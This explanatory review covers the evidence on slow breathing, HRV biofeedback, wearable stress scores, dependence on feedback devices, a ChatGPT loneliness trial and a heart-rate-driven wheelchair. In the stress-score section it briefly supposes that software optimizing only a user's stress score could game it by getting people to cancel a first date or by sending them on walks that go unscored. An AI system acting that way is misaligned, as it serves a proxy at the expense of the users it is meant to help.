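Fincham, Strauss and Cavanagh (2023), in *Effect of coherent breathing on mental health and wellbeing*, gave their control group a convincing breathing exercise instead of putting them on a waiting list, where people know they are not getting the treatment. They recruited 400 adults online and asked them to follow a recording for about ten minutes a day over four weeks. Everyone heard the same guide and background sound and was told to breathe gently through the nose and into the belly. Only the pace differed. Half the participants breathed about 5.5 times a minute, close to resonance, and half breathed 12 times a minute, at the low end of the normal range.

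The researchers called both exercises "rhythmic breathing", and participants found them equally credible. None of the 155 people who later tried to guess what the trial was testing got it right.

Stress fell by three points on a 42-point scale in both groups. Anxiety, depression and wellbeing also improved equally, but sleep did not change. The slower pace had no advantage even among people who started with above-normal stress. With about 190 people left in each group, chance could shift the difference by only about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The trial therefore rules out more than a small advantage for breathing near resonance, at least at this dose.

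In an earlier meta-analysis, the same team found that breathing exercises reduced stress by 0.35 standard deviations compared with control groups that did no breathing exercise. Most of the trials used slow breathing. The placebo result suggests that much of this benefit may come from doing a daily exercise that seems likely to work.

Fincham and colleagues offer several defences of slow breathing. Participants reported only about 20 sessions each, and nobody checked whether they were breathing correctly. Breathing 12 times a minute may itself be a treatment, since it is slower than many people's normal pace and the recording encouraged nasal, abdominal breathing. The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show whether either exercise helped. But if both did, the people breathing 12 times a minute benefited without breathing at the pace that produces resonance.

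Some evidence points the other way. *Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Training Can Improve Menopausal Symptoms and Psychological Well-Being*, a trial in women who had had breast cancer, also included a control group that did paced breathing. As its title suggests, the result was favourable for biofeedback at six breaths a minute. Slow breathing may help more with symptoms such as hot flushes than with everyday stress.

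### Rewarding smaller swings

Researchers can also test the signal by keeping the sensor and reversing the reward. *Effects of a 5-week heart rate biofeedback randomized intervention on texture* describes a sham in which the software subtracts the usual score from ten and displays the result as "calmness", so participants score higher when the swings in their heart rate are smaller.

TrialX's *Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Following Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a trial in people with mild brain injury that also used a sham designed to reduce swings in heart rate. Forty-nine people completed the trial, which offered five weekly sessions. Performance on thinking tests improved over time in both groups, with no difference between them. Real feedback had no significant advantage for stress or life satisfaction. Depression improved noticeably with real feedback, but the researchers did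 not find emotional benefits clearly specific to it.

Real feedback did increase the ratio of slow to fast swings in heart rate, which the researchers took as a sign of better regulation and resilience to stress. But the ratio may have risen simply because trained people breathed more slowly during the recordings. Breathing fewer than nine times a minute moves the swings caused by breathing from the fast band to the slow one, which raises the ratio. Siebieszuk and colleagues note that researchers now discourage using the ratio during slow breathing to measure balance in the nervous system.

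Saito and colleagues tested 40 students with relatively high anxiety. One group did HRV biofeedback at their personal pace. The others breathed 10 to 14 times a minute, at whichever pace affected the slow swings least, and saw no live heart trace. After three weeks, resting HRV had risen more in the biofeedback group, but anxiety had not fallen more than in the other group.

The students also named the colours of tinted faces, a task in which anxious people tend to respond more slowly to angry or disgusted expressions. Biofeedback did not reduce this delay, and brain recordings showed no difference between the groups. With about 20 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a medium-sized benefit.

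### Does resting HRV explain the benefit?

HRV rises almost automatically during slow breathing, so a lasting rise at rest would be a better sign that training had changed something. Sumińska and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found small increases in HRV, about 0.3 standard deviations, and a third that found no overall effect.

The results of a single study can look better than they are. In *The Influence of Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback on Cardiac Regulation*, resting HRV rose from 54 to 63 milliseconds after biofeedback, with no significant change in the control group. But the control group started at 69 and also ended at 63, so the trained group may have started with unusually low readings.

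Spizzirri and Buchanan studied 12 postgraduates who were writing their dissertations. Six of them breathed at their personal pace for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, their resting HRV had risen by 37 milliseconds, while the other six students' had fallen by 15 (p = .026). Perceived stress did not differ significantly between the groups. Among the six who did the breathing, changes in HRV and stress were almost uncorrelated (−0.14).

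Stress fell by 6 points on a 40-point scale in the breathing group and rose by 4.5 in the other. That difference would matter a great deal if it were real, but it is easy to read too much into it. With six people, a correlation has to be close to 0.9 to reach significance, so Spizzirri and Buchanan warn against concluding that HRV and stress are unrelated.

Sumińska and colleagues followed 80 stressed adults. Stress fell in those who trained but not in those on a waiting list. Resting HRV did not rise in any group, and by two of the three measures it fell slightly in all of them. Changes in resting HRV did not predict changes in stress, anxiety or depression.

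The opposing evidence comes from *Changes in Negative Emotions Across Five Weeks of HRV Biofeedback Intervention*, which found that changes in resting HRV statistically accounted for changes in negative emotions, as we would expect if biofeedback affected emotions by changing resting HRV. But both changes happened over the same five weeks, so something else, such as better sleep or an easier month at work, could have caused both.

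### What the sensor adds

The sensor could help find each person's best breathing pace. Sumińska's trial tested this by training one group at a personal pace, remeasured every week, and another at six breaths a minute. It used the same stress questionnaire as Fincham's trial.

| Group | Stress before | Stress after four weeks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fincham and colleagues: recording, 5.5 breaths a minute | 15.7 | 12.7 | 3.0 |
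| Fincham and colleagues: recording, 12 breaths a minute | 15.6 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| Sumińska and colleagues: biofeedback, personal pace | 20.6 | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Sumińska and colleagues: biofeedback, 6 breaths a minute | 19.0 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| Sumińska and colleagues: waiting list | 15.4 | 15.1 | 0.4 |

*Average scores on a scale from 0 to 42. Falls are calculated from unrounded scores.*

The group with a personal pace improved more than the group with a fixed pace, but the difference was not statistically significant. The personal-pace group also started with more stress, so it had more room to improve. The data were less than twice as likely if the paces were equally good as if one was better, which is weak evidence either way. The analysis left out people who stopped practising.

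Both biofeedback groups improved much more than the people who followed Fincham's recordings, but the sensor may not be the reason. Sumińska and colleagues recruited people because they were stressed, gave them individual coaching every week and asked them to practise for twice as long each day. Participants had four 15-minute sessions with live feedback and did an average of 21 sessions at home, where they were meant to follow a video for 20 minutes each time. If they did the full 20 minutes, about seven eighths of their practice was ordinary paced breathing without a sensor.

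Few experiments have directly compared live feedback with paced breathing alone. *Evaluating the Role of Breathing Guidance on Game-Based Interventions for Relaxation Training* describes two. In one, people who had practised with a biofeedback game were no better at using the skill afterwards than people who had used a breathing app. In the other, HRV biofeedback produced larger slow swings in heart rate than paced breathing did, and people found it less stressful than following a pacing signal.

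The best evidence for the sensor concerns blood pressure. Sumińska and colleagues describe a 2012 trial by Lin and colleagues in people with borderline high blood pressure. Systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell more with biofeedback at a personal pace than with abdominal breathing at six breaths a minute. Biofeedback also made the baroreflex more sensitive. Because this reflex controls blood pressure, the training is only a few steps from the outcome, much as with beta bursts and the speed of a pinch. Everyday stress also depends on deadlines, money and other people, which a more sensitive baroreflex does not change.

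A coding error created an accidental test of the virtual boat's feedback. The boat was supposed to speed up as the player's heart slowed, but it sped up when the heart sped up instead. Players still learned to breathe slowly. Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues think that nobody noticed the error, since players had no reference point for the boat's speed and were concentrating on prompts to inhale, hold and exhale. The prompts were enough to teach the skill despite the backwards reward, although players still had some accurate feedback because they could see a correct trace of their pulse.

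A sensor can still show a coach whether someone is breathing as instructed, which Fincham and colleagues could not check. But there is no good evidence that slow breathing with live feedback reduces stress or anxiety much more than slow breathing with a free pacing app. People with raised blood pressure have more reason to try live feedback.

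## Stress scores on watches and rings

About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025). Many watches and rings show a stress score. The score reflects how activated the body is, but it is a poor guide to whether the wearer feels stressed.

### From pulse to score

Garmin's watches use an algorithm from Firstbeat, a Finnish company. Firstbeat's *Stress and Recovery Analysis Method Based on 24-hour Heart Rate Variability* (2014) describes the basic method, which starts from the gaps between heartbeats. The software corrects beats that the sensor missed or detected by mistake, then uses the pattern of gaps to estimate how fast the wearer is breathing and how much oxygen they are using. It divides the day into stretches in which the body is in a steady state and sorts them by elimination:

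1. If oxygen use is above a fifth of the wearer's maximum, the stretch counts as physical activity. The software also sets aside the recovery period after exercise.
2. If the heart is slow for that person and HRV is high, the stretch counts as recovery.
3. If the heart is faster than usual, HRV is below the person's resting level and breathing is slow relative to heart rate, the stretch counts as stress.
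4. Anything else stays unclassified.

The procedure does not take into account whether the wearer is upset. Firstbeat defines stress as a state in which the sympathetic nervous system dominates, and acknowledges that the body responds similarly to positive and negative stress. In its recordings of about 20,000 people, stress took up 51% of an average day, or more than 12 hours. The share was 52% on workdays and 49% on days off, a smaller difference than most people would expect.

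Other makers use different signals. The Oura ring combines heart rate, HRV, movement and skin temperature. Temperature is included because stress narrows the blood vessels in the fingers, which cools them. Oura's *Daytime Stress* explains that the ring compares the readings with a personal baseline updated daily and sorts them into four levels from "restored" to "stressed". Fitbit's Sense 2 watch also measures skin conductance, which changes with tiny amounts of sweat. According to Google's *How we trained Fitbit’s Body Response feature to detect stress*, the company trained the algorithm on data from people who went through a mock job interview and a surprise maths test in front of three judges. It then checked the algorithm against stress logs that people kept during a week of everyday life.

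Makers disagree on whether the score should include HRV. NOWATCH's *Stress Gauge* uses heart rate and movement but leaves out HRV, which the company considers unsuitable for continuous monitoring in daily life.

Garmin, Oura and Fitbit disclose which signals they use but not exactly how they combine them. Oura says it validated its score in internal studies by comparing it with other companies' products and with users' own estimates of their stress, but its explanation for customers does not include the results.

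### The large student study

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) is the best independent test. The researchers gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin watch for 85 days. Four times a day, a phone app asked the students to rate their agreement with statements such as "I feel stressed right now" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the watch's stress score over the half hour around each answer. They had enough data on stress from 730 students.

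The analysis compared each student with themselves at other times, so naturally faster hearts in some students did not affect the result. When a student's stress rating was one point higher, the watch's score was on average only 0.49 points higher on its scale of 0 to 100, so going from no stress to the maximum would raise the score by about three points. Between the first and last prompts of the day, the score rose by about 23 points even if the student felt no more stressed.

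The watch did better on sleep and slightly better on tiredness. The researchers compared tiredness with Garmin's "body battery", an estimate of the wearer's remaining energy.

| What students rated | What the watch measured | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Stress right now | Stress score | 0.026 |
| Tiredness right now | Body battery | −0.082 |
| Quality of last night's sleep | Hours of sleep | 0.26 |

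*Associations within the same person, in standard deviations. The figure for tiredness should be negative, because a high body battery means more energy.*

The link between felt stress and the score also varied from person to person. If the differences follow the bell curve that the researchers' model assumes, about a third of students tended, if anything, to have lower scores when they felt more stressed.

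The result did not depend much on how the researchers matched scores to answers. They tried 15 combinations of timing, from 15 minutes to four hours, and the average link ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 points. They also tried the highest score in each period, in case people remember the peak, but this made the link only slightly stronger.

The study may understate how well the watch detects stress. The students were mostly calm, with an average stress rating of 2.4 out of 7, and the researchers had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. A score that misses small changes in everyday stress might still detect a crisis. Measuring stress with a single question may also have weakened the link, but the sleep rating used a single question too, and its association with the watch's measurement was ten times as strong.

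### Studies with better agreement

*Are you stressed or just excited?* asked 95 students about their emotions five times a day for 28 days. Garmin's stress score was lower when they felt calm or relaxed, as it should be. It was associated with moderately and highly intense positive emotions, but not with negative ones. The researchers conclude that the name "Stress Score" is incorrect and misleads consumers.

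A small pilot study by Jun, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults*, was more encouraging. The researchers followed 20 people for two weeks and averaged their Garmin stress scores over the hour before each survey. Scores tended to be higher when people reported stress of any kind, though not every link was statistically significant. The strongest link was with microaggressions, such as hearing someone use the wrong pronoun.

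The participants were chosen because they had experienced discrimination, and most of the questions asked about specific events. That could explain the better agreement, since an insult is easier to identify than a vague feeling of stress. But only 14 people answered the questions about microaggressions, so the better agreement could also be due to chance.

Jun and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Rosenbach and colleagues in which Garmin's stress score differed significantly between stress and rest. But according to the review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, the score was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed the participants said they felt. Heart rate alone was more strongly associated with their answers, so the extra processing behind the score may not have added much.

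Firstbeat cites a study in which people with higher stress readings at work were less content there, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.51 on two workdays. These correlations are far stronger than any in the student study, but they come from comparing different people on the same day. Less active people also tend to have higher stress readings, and they may be less content for other reasons. The correlations therefore don't show that a person's score will fall when their job improves.

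A better algorithm could probably close some of the gap. Tutunji et al. (2023) found that wearables detect momentary stress best when software compares each person's data with their own past data. They also warn that arousal occurs in both good and bad situations, so software needs to know the context.

### Why a good evening can count as stress

Excitement speeds up the heart and lowers HRV, much as worry does. Garmin's *Stress Tracking* says that a first date or a new job can raise the score, and Oura gives the example of a dinner party with friends. When Eiko Fried, one of the researchers behind the student study, met an old friend at a wedding, his watch registered stress, according to Android Authority's *Study finds your smartwatch might be way off* (2025).

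Other causes are purely physical. Firstbeat's list includes coffee, alcohol, hangovers, infections, pregnancy, digestion and saunas. Siepe and colleagues describe a study in which Garmin's stress readings rose after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. These readings are not necessarily errors, because someone whose score rises for no obvious reason may be getting ill and could reasonably decide to go to bed early.

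Exercise would also look like stress, so Garmin and Oura stop scoring while the wearer is active. Heart rate can stay high after the movement ends, and Oura labels such periods "post-activity stress". The pause can also miss real stress, since someone who paces around the kitchen after an argument may get no score for that time.

Software designed only to lower a user's stress score could do so as well by getting them to cancel a first date as by helping them end a quarrel. It could also learn to send people for a walk whenever their scores rise, because readings missed during the walk can't raise the average.

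Slow breathing would probably also lower the score whether or not the wearer felt better, as the virtual dungeon showed. Some Garmin watches suggest a breathing exercise when the score is unusually high. This may still be good advice, but a lower score afterward is not evidence that the exercise worked.

Different signals can also give conflicting indications of what helps. Brown, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights*, asked seven students to log events and activities while wearing Garmin watches for four weeks. Deliberate rest lowered their stress scores by roughly 8 to 14 points. Mindfulness lowered their HRV, which most apps would treat as a bad sign. The sample is too small to show much about mindfulness in general, but an app that chose activities by their effect on HRV would have steered these students away from it.

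### What the score does to its wearer

Much of the worry about trackers began with sleep. In 2017, the psychologist Kelly Baron and colleagues described three patients whose efforts to improve their sleep data seemed to be making their sleep problems worse. They called this orthosomnia. One woman's laboratory recording showed that she had slept deeply, but she still wanted to know why her tracker showed poor sleep. The patients also spent too long in bed to increase the hours on the tracker, a form of proxy gaming that can make insomnia worse.

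Three case reports can show that something happens, but not how often or whether the tracker caused it. Jahrami and colleagues surveyed 523 people in 2024 and estimated that 3% to 14% had orthosomnia, depending on how strictly it was defined. In another 2024 survey, of people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), Rosman and colleagues found that about one in five of those with a wearable became anxious when it alerted them to an irregular rhythm. Wearable users were also more preoccupied with their symptoms than other patients. But anxious people may be more likely to buy a watch, and a survey at a single point in time cannot rule that out as the explanation.

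In the experiment described earlier, false sleep scores made people with insomnia feel less alert, so a bad score can do harm even when it is wrong. A 2023 trial by Spina and colleagues shows that real sleep data can help. They randomly assigned 113 people with insomnia symptoms either to five weeks of sleep tracking, with help interpreting the data, or to education about good sleep habits. At the end, insomnia was about half a standard deviation less severe in the tracking group, and anxiety and depression did not differ meaningfully between the groups. Because the tracking came with guidance, the trial doesn't show what happens to someone who buys a tracker and worries about the numbers without such help.

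There is less evidence on stress scores themselves. The Miami Herald's *Inside Oura’s 31-day cumulative stress score* reports experts' warnings that watching a stress score can itself be stressful. Oura users who find the score stressful cannot hide the feature or turn it off.

The score may also reassure people more than it should. In the student study, 56.7% of stress readings fell between 0 and 25, which Garmin labels as rest, and an unusually large number were exactly 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the company may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. If so, the score is already designed partly to please customers as well as to measure their stress.

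Some people learn something useful from their stress scores. One student in the pilot by Brown and colleagues saw on their watch that their stress was highest before meetings and fell as the meetings went on. The student concluded from this that they had been worrying more than necessary, and tried positive self-talk beforehand. The pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether such insights reduce stress.

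In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could help with the interpretation. Sixty adults talked to a chatbot about their stress every other day for four weeks. For half of them, the chatbot also had a summary of data from their Oura rings. That half praised the chatbot's personalization about three times as often as the other half (44% compared with 14%). Their perceived stress fell by 14.2%, compared with 3.6% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

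The participants were not randomly assigned to groups. Their group depended partly on which of two advertisements they answered, and only one offered the chance to try a smart ring, so the ring group may have been keener on the technology from the start. As a sensible precaution, the chatbot had instructions to give priority to the person's own account when it disagreed with the ring data.

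## What happens when the feedback is taken away

Suppose Anna meditates with a headband every day for a year and then loses it. She could depend on it in four ways, and each needs its own evidence.

| Kind of dependence | What happens to Anna | What would demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance that needs the signal | She can't reach the "calm" state without the birdsong | People who control a signal with feedback lose control when the feedback stops |
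| Benefit that ends with use | Her anxiety returns, or she stops meditating | People randomly assigned to stop lose their gains, while those who continue keep them |
| Distrust of her own bodily sense | She feels calm but doesn't believe it | People assigned a device become less accurate or less confident in judging their own state |
| Compulsive use | She buys another headband that evening and neglects her friends to use it | People try to cut down and fail, or carry on despite harm to their sleep, work or relationships |

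A benefit that ends when people stop using a device is not always a problem, since glasses also help only while worn. It is worse if people end up worse off than if they had never used the device. Detecting that requires a comparison group that never used it.

Loss of motivation after tracking stops has the best experimental support, though the experiments were short. After neurofeedback training ends, people have mostly kept both their control of the signal and their improvement, at least for a while. The evidence on compulsive use is correlational, and the idea that people come to distrust their own sense of their bodies is still a conjecture.

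### Can too much feedback weaken a skill?

Researchers who study how people learn movements have worried about this for decades. In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis, which holds that feedback steers learners towards the right movement during practice, but that those who get it constantly may come to rely on it. A shooter who hears where every bullet landed can correct the next shot without noticing how the last one felt. Schmidt and Shapiro told the US Army in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* that six experiments pointed to this kind of over-reliance. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite wrote in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that the risk should be greater when the feedback guides the learner more heavily.

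In the best-known experiment, from 1990, Winstein and Schmidt had people practise a pattern of arm movements with a lever. One group got feedback after every attempt, and another after half of them, mostly early in practice. When both groups tried the movement without feedback a day later, the group that had received less feedback was more accurate.

The finding has not held up well as a general rule. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list several studies in which constant feedback did not harm learning, including the first experiment in Winstein and Schmidt's own paper. For a difficult skill, more feedback may even be better. In Wulf, Shea and Matschiner's *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning* (1998), frequent feedback helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator. In a later golf experiment, *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects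 on learning*, reducing the feedback made little difference.

Textbooks still teach the guidance hypothesis as a basic principle, as McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) note in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*. The best test of it is *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, which pooled 37 studies with 1,145 participants. Compared with constant feedback, reduced feedback had an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations soon after practice and 0.21 after a delay of about a day. The hypothesis predicts a growing advantage like this, but the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance (p = .47). Most of the 74 eligible articles had missing data, so the pooled studies may not be typical.

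It is unclear how far this applies to body signals. A golfer can feel a bad swing, but people have no obvious sensation of their theta waves, so they may need more feedback to learn anything. But neurofeedback usually arrives several times a second during the attempt, which guides people more heavily than a score given afterwards.

### Controlling the signal without the screen

Neurofeedback researchers can check for the first kind of dependence with a transfer test, in which people try to control the signal as before but with the feedback switched off. *A systematic review of fMRI neurofeedback reporting and effects in clinical populations* (Tursic, Eck and colleagues, 2020) covers 62 studies of patients who trained in a brain scanner, 29 of which (47%) included such a test. Participants could still control the signal in 20 of the 25 studies that reported the result, though in two of those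 20 only some participants could.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because success meant only that people's brain activity during the attempt differed from their activity in a comparison condition such as rest. A patient who recalls a happy memory may produce that difference without any training. Most of the control groups with reported results also succeeded by a similar standard, although some were getting real feedback too.

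*The efficacy of real-time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback for psychiatric illness* (Dudek and Dodell-Feder, 2021) avoided this problem by pooling only studies that compared patients with a control group. Trained patients controlled the signal better than the control groups by 0.59 standard deviations with the feedback on and by 0.84 with it off. Each figure leaves out one outlying result. With those results included, the advantages were 0.52 with feedback and 0.68 without it. The estimates are too uncertain to show that patients did better without feedback, but there is no sign that their control collapsed.

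The transfer test in a trial of adolescents with Tourette's syndrome was the outlier. The control group regulated the target region better than the group given real feedback, but the real-feedback group's tics improved more. If the result is right, the adolescents benefited without needing the signal or the skill it was supposed to teach.

These tests are a mild form of withdrawal. The patients in Dudek and Dodell-Feder's analysis had trained for an average of 24 minutes in total, so their results can't show what would happen to Anna after a year of daily use. The tests also usually take place in the same scanner and with the same instructions as the training, within days of the last session.

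Other parts of the field vary widely in how often they test for transfer. The review *Amygdala Modulation During Emotion Regulation Training With fMRI-Based Neurofeedback* found transfer tests in 11 of 19 studies. *Neurofeedback and the Aging Brain* found none in studies of training for people with dementia or milder memory problems.

Training based on slow shifts in the brain's electrical activity has the best record. *How standardized are “standard protocols”?* reports that almost all of its treatment studies included attempts without continuous feedback. In some, these made up 20% of attempts in the first week, 40% in the second and 50% after that. This schedule resembles Winstein and Schmidt's and lets patients practice without the screen before they have to manage without it.

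Whether the training helps with anything else also matters more than control of the signal. In *Closed-Loop Frontal Midlineθ Neurofeedback*, Brandmeyer and Delorme (2020) trained 12 people to raise theta activity at the front of the head by focusing on their breath, while 12 others received yoked sham feedback. Everyone did three mental tasks without feedback before and after the eight sessions. The real-feedback group became faster but no more accurate on a memory task, and did no better on the other two.

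Expectation could explain even the gain in speed. Eight of the 12 people given sham feedback noticed that the colours on the screen did not match what they were doing, while everyone given real feedback felt they had succeeded.

### Improvement after the last session

If patients depended on neurofeedback to stay well, they should relapse when it stops. Only ten of the 62 studies in Tursic and colleagues' review followed people up, between 2 and 56 weeks after training. The improvement lasted or grew in eight of them and disappeared in two. The studies with the longest follow-ups all had favourable results.

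One of the eight is a 2018 study by Rance and colleagues, which combined ten people with contamination anxiety and twenty with Tourette's syndrome. Their symptoms kept improving for weeks after the training ended. This is nearly the opposite of dependence, and may have happened because people kept practising what they had learned. Researchers know little about how such changes develop over time, as Hampson (2017) pointed out in *Time course of clinical changes associated with neurofeedback*.

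But lasting improvement doesn't show that the brain signal caused it, since children given sham feedback in the Neurofeedback Collaborative Group's ADHD trial also kept their gains. These results are still evidence against relapse after training, whatever caused the improvement.

Delayed improvement would also complicate trials that give the same people both treatments. Someone who gets real feedback first might still be improving from it during the sham sessions, which would make the sham look better than it is. The three-month gap in Schabus's insomnia trial should have reduced this problem.

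Some gains do fade after training ends. *Amygdala-targeted neurofeedback for dissociative symptoms in PTSD* includes follow-up data on 12 people with post-traumatic stress disorder who had symptoms of dissociation, such as feeling detached from themselves. Their average score fell from 3.9 to 1.8 during training, then rose to 2.4 over the next three months. They were still better off than at the start, but with so few people, the improvement could be due to chance (p = .07). Memory gains lasted in the two dementia studies with follow-up, but scores on general cognitive tests returned to their earlier level in one, and brain activity returned to its earlier level in the other.

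The trained signal can fade much sooner than the benefit. In Schabus's patients, the increase in sensorimotor rhythm was gone within minutes after a session, but they still felt that they slept better. Syrjänen and colleagues cite experiments in which the signal lasted longer, with cats still producing more of the rhythm a month after training.

### Walking and reading without a counter

Activity trackers don't train a bodily skill, so the main risk is to motivation. A person who walks for pleasure may start walking for the step count, and then have less reason to walk when the count is no longer available.

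Fuqua School of Business' *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier* describes six experiments in which Jordan Etkin of Duke University tested this. In one, 95 students carried a pedometer for a day. Some could see their step count, while the others had the display taped shut and believed they were testing the device for comfort. Those who could see their steps walked further but enjoyed walking less, even though nearly all of them had chosen to wear the pedometer.

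In a follow-up with 100 participants, Etkin told some people to check their steps only if they wanted to, and 71% of them later said they had checked regularly. People who could see their steps were also less happy and satisfied at the end of the day, but an app that optimized step counts would have recorded both experiments as successes.

Only one of the experiments took the counter away and measured what people did next. Etkin had 236 people read for eight minutes, some with a running count of their pages, and then had everyone read for two more minutes without a count. People who had lost the count read less in those two minutes than people who had never had it. This is the stronger form of the second kind of dependence, because the comparison is with people who never used the device. Another 66 people read for eight minutes and could then choose whether to continue, and those who had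 seen their progress were less likely to keep reading.

A further comparison suggests that the counting itself affected enjoyment. People who had to remember an eight-digit number while reading got through less but enjoyed it no less, so distraction alone was not responsible. But counting also makes people do more, so the tracked readers may have enjoyed reading less because they were more tired or had had enough of the text.

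Counting also didn't reduce enjoyment when Etkin described the reading as useful and educational instead of fun. Someone who walks because a doctor told them to may therefore lose little enjoyment by using a tracker. These experiments covered only minutes or a single day, and the effect may be different for someone who has worn a watch for years.

*I track, therefore I walk* (Attig and Franke, 2018) surveyed 210 activity tracker users. Their answers to questions about being without the tracker indicated that they would feel less motivated to be active. The effect was stronger in people who exercised for external reasons, such as rewards, and weaker in those who enjoyed exercise for its own sake. This makes it more plausible that Etkin's result holds outside the laboratory. But the study did not take anyone's tracker away, and people may be bad at predicting whether they would skip a walk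 without one.

Most users will eventually stop getting this feedback in everyday life. In *Abandonment of personal quantification*, Attig and Franke note that many people stop using their trackers after only a few months. These people are clearly not hooked, but it matters more for their health whether they then walk less than they did before buying the tracker.

### Trusting the device over the body

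The experiments with false sleep scores come closest to showing that a device can override a person's own sense of their body. But people who accept a device's readings while they have it may still be able to judge for themselves once it is gone. To test whether they come to distrust their own judgment in a lasting way, researchers could assign some people to wear a tracker for several months, take it away, and then ask both them and people who had never worn one to estimate how well they had slept on nights recorded in a laboratory. If the former users were less accurate or less confident, the worry would be justified.

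A person who compares their own guess with an accurate reading every morning might instead get better at noticing how they feel. People can learn less from a stress score that barely tracks felt stress, and there is more reason to worry about those who defer to it.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

The most relevant trial on compulsive use involves ChatGPT, which responded to what people told it about their feelings but did not read body signals. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers were from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

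The researchers randomly assigned each participant a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation. Some people could talk about anything, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events had shaped technology. The researchers asked people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes but did not assign how long they used it beyond that.

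People who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. They also socialized less and reported more problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences. These links remained after the researchers accounted for people's starting scores, so they don't merely reflect people who were already lonelier talking to the chatbot more. But events during the month might also have contributed to the links. For example, someone who argued with a friend might have both seen fewer people and talked to the chatbot more.

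The differences between assigned groups were smaller and less alarming. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those assigned the neutral voice scored 0.07 points lower for dependence on a five-point scale than those assigned text, and those assigned the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower. People given personal prompts were slightly less dependent than those who could choose their topic, but slightly lonelier.

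Even these comparisons do not rest purely on random assignment, because the form of the chatbot affected how long people used it. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. If a pleasant voice keeps people talking and longer use is harmful, comparing people with equal usage leaves out the harm from the extra use. The advantage of the voices also faded among heavier users, but people chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavier use may not be what caused the fading.

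The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made anyone more dependent or lonely than they would otherwise have been. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time with other people, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both.

The dependence scale included questions about distress at being separated from the chatbot, and scores were low, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. But such questions measure how attached people feel, and can't replace observing people during a period without the chatbot.

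If compulsive use is a problem, it may be concentrated in a small group. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found, in a companion analysis of more than three million conversations, that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. A trial of ordinary users could find almost no average harm and still miss serious dependence among these few.

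## Systems that choose the stimulus themselves

Reinforcement learning software can discover how to change a signal, which people had to do for themselves in the neurofeedback trials. The software tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and gradually chooses the actions that bring higher rewards more often. In a few experiments, the reward has been based on measurements of a person's body.

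### A wheelchair that learns when to push

Pushing a manual wheelchair can injure the shoulders, while a powered one gives its user little exercise. Zahid, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *PulseRide*, describe a compromise. They fitted two motors to an ordinary wheelchair and had software learn when to switch them on, so that the user's heart rate would stay in a moderate zone. As in any reinforcement learning system, three things define the task:

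- The **state** is the information the software has when it chooses. PulseRide uses heart rate, speed, its own previous action and a summary of the heart's recent electrical activity.
- The **action** is to switch the motors on or off. The software chooses again every two seconds.
- The **reward** is up to 1.2 points when heart rate and speed are both moderate for that user. It shrinks as either climbs too high, and reaching an extreme costs 1.2 points and ends the attempt.

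The part of the software that chooses is called the agent. It estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state, and corrects the estimate, Q, after every step:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state)

Here α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, which is 0.99 in PulseRide, makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose the agent's estimate for switching the motors on is 5. It switches them on, earns 1.2 points and reaches a state where its best estimate is 6. This experience gives a value of 1.2 + 0.99 × 6, or 7.14. If α is 0.1, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.21.

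Each user first pushed the chair at low, medium and high effort, which set their personal zones. The agent then trained with them for 20 minutes, or 600 decisions. Almost all its choices were random at first, and about 5% still were at the end. The screen sometimes showed instructions to speed up or slow down, so that the agent would train on more than a comfortable pace.

Ten adults without disabilities then tested the chair. On a slate floor, their heart rates were in the moderate zone 86% of the time with PulseRide and 72% of the time in a manual wheelchair. On carpet, where pushing is harder and the agent had never trained, the figures were 73% and 43%. They also used their arm muscles less often with PulseRide.

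Heart rates outside the zone were nearly always too high, so the chair mainly prevented overexertion. Its motors couldn't brake, so it could not slow anyone down. Three users spent only 34% to 53% of the time in the zone. The test can't show whether PulseRide would help someone who gets too little exercise.

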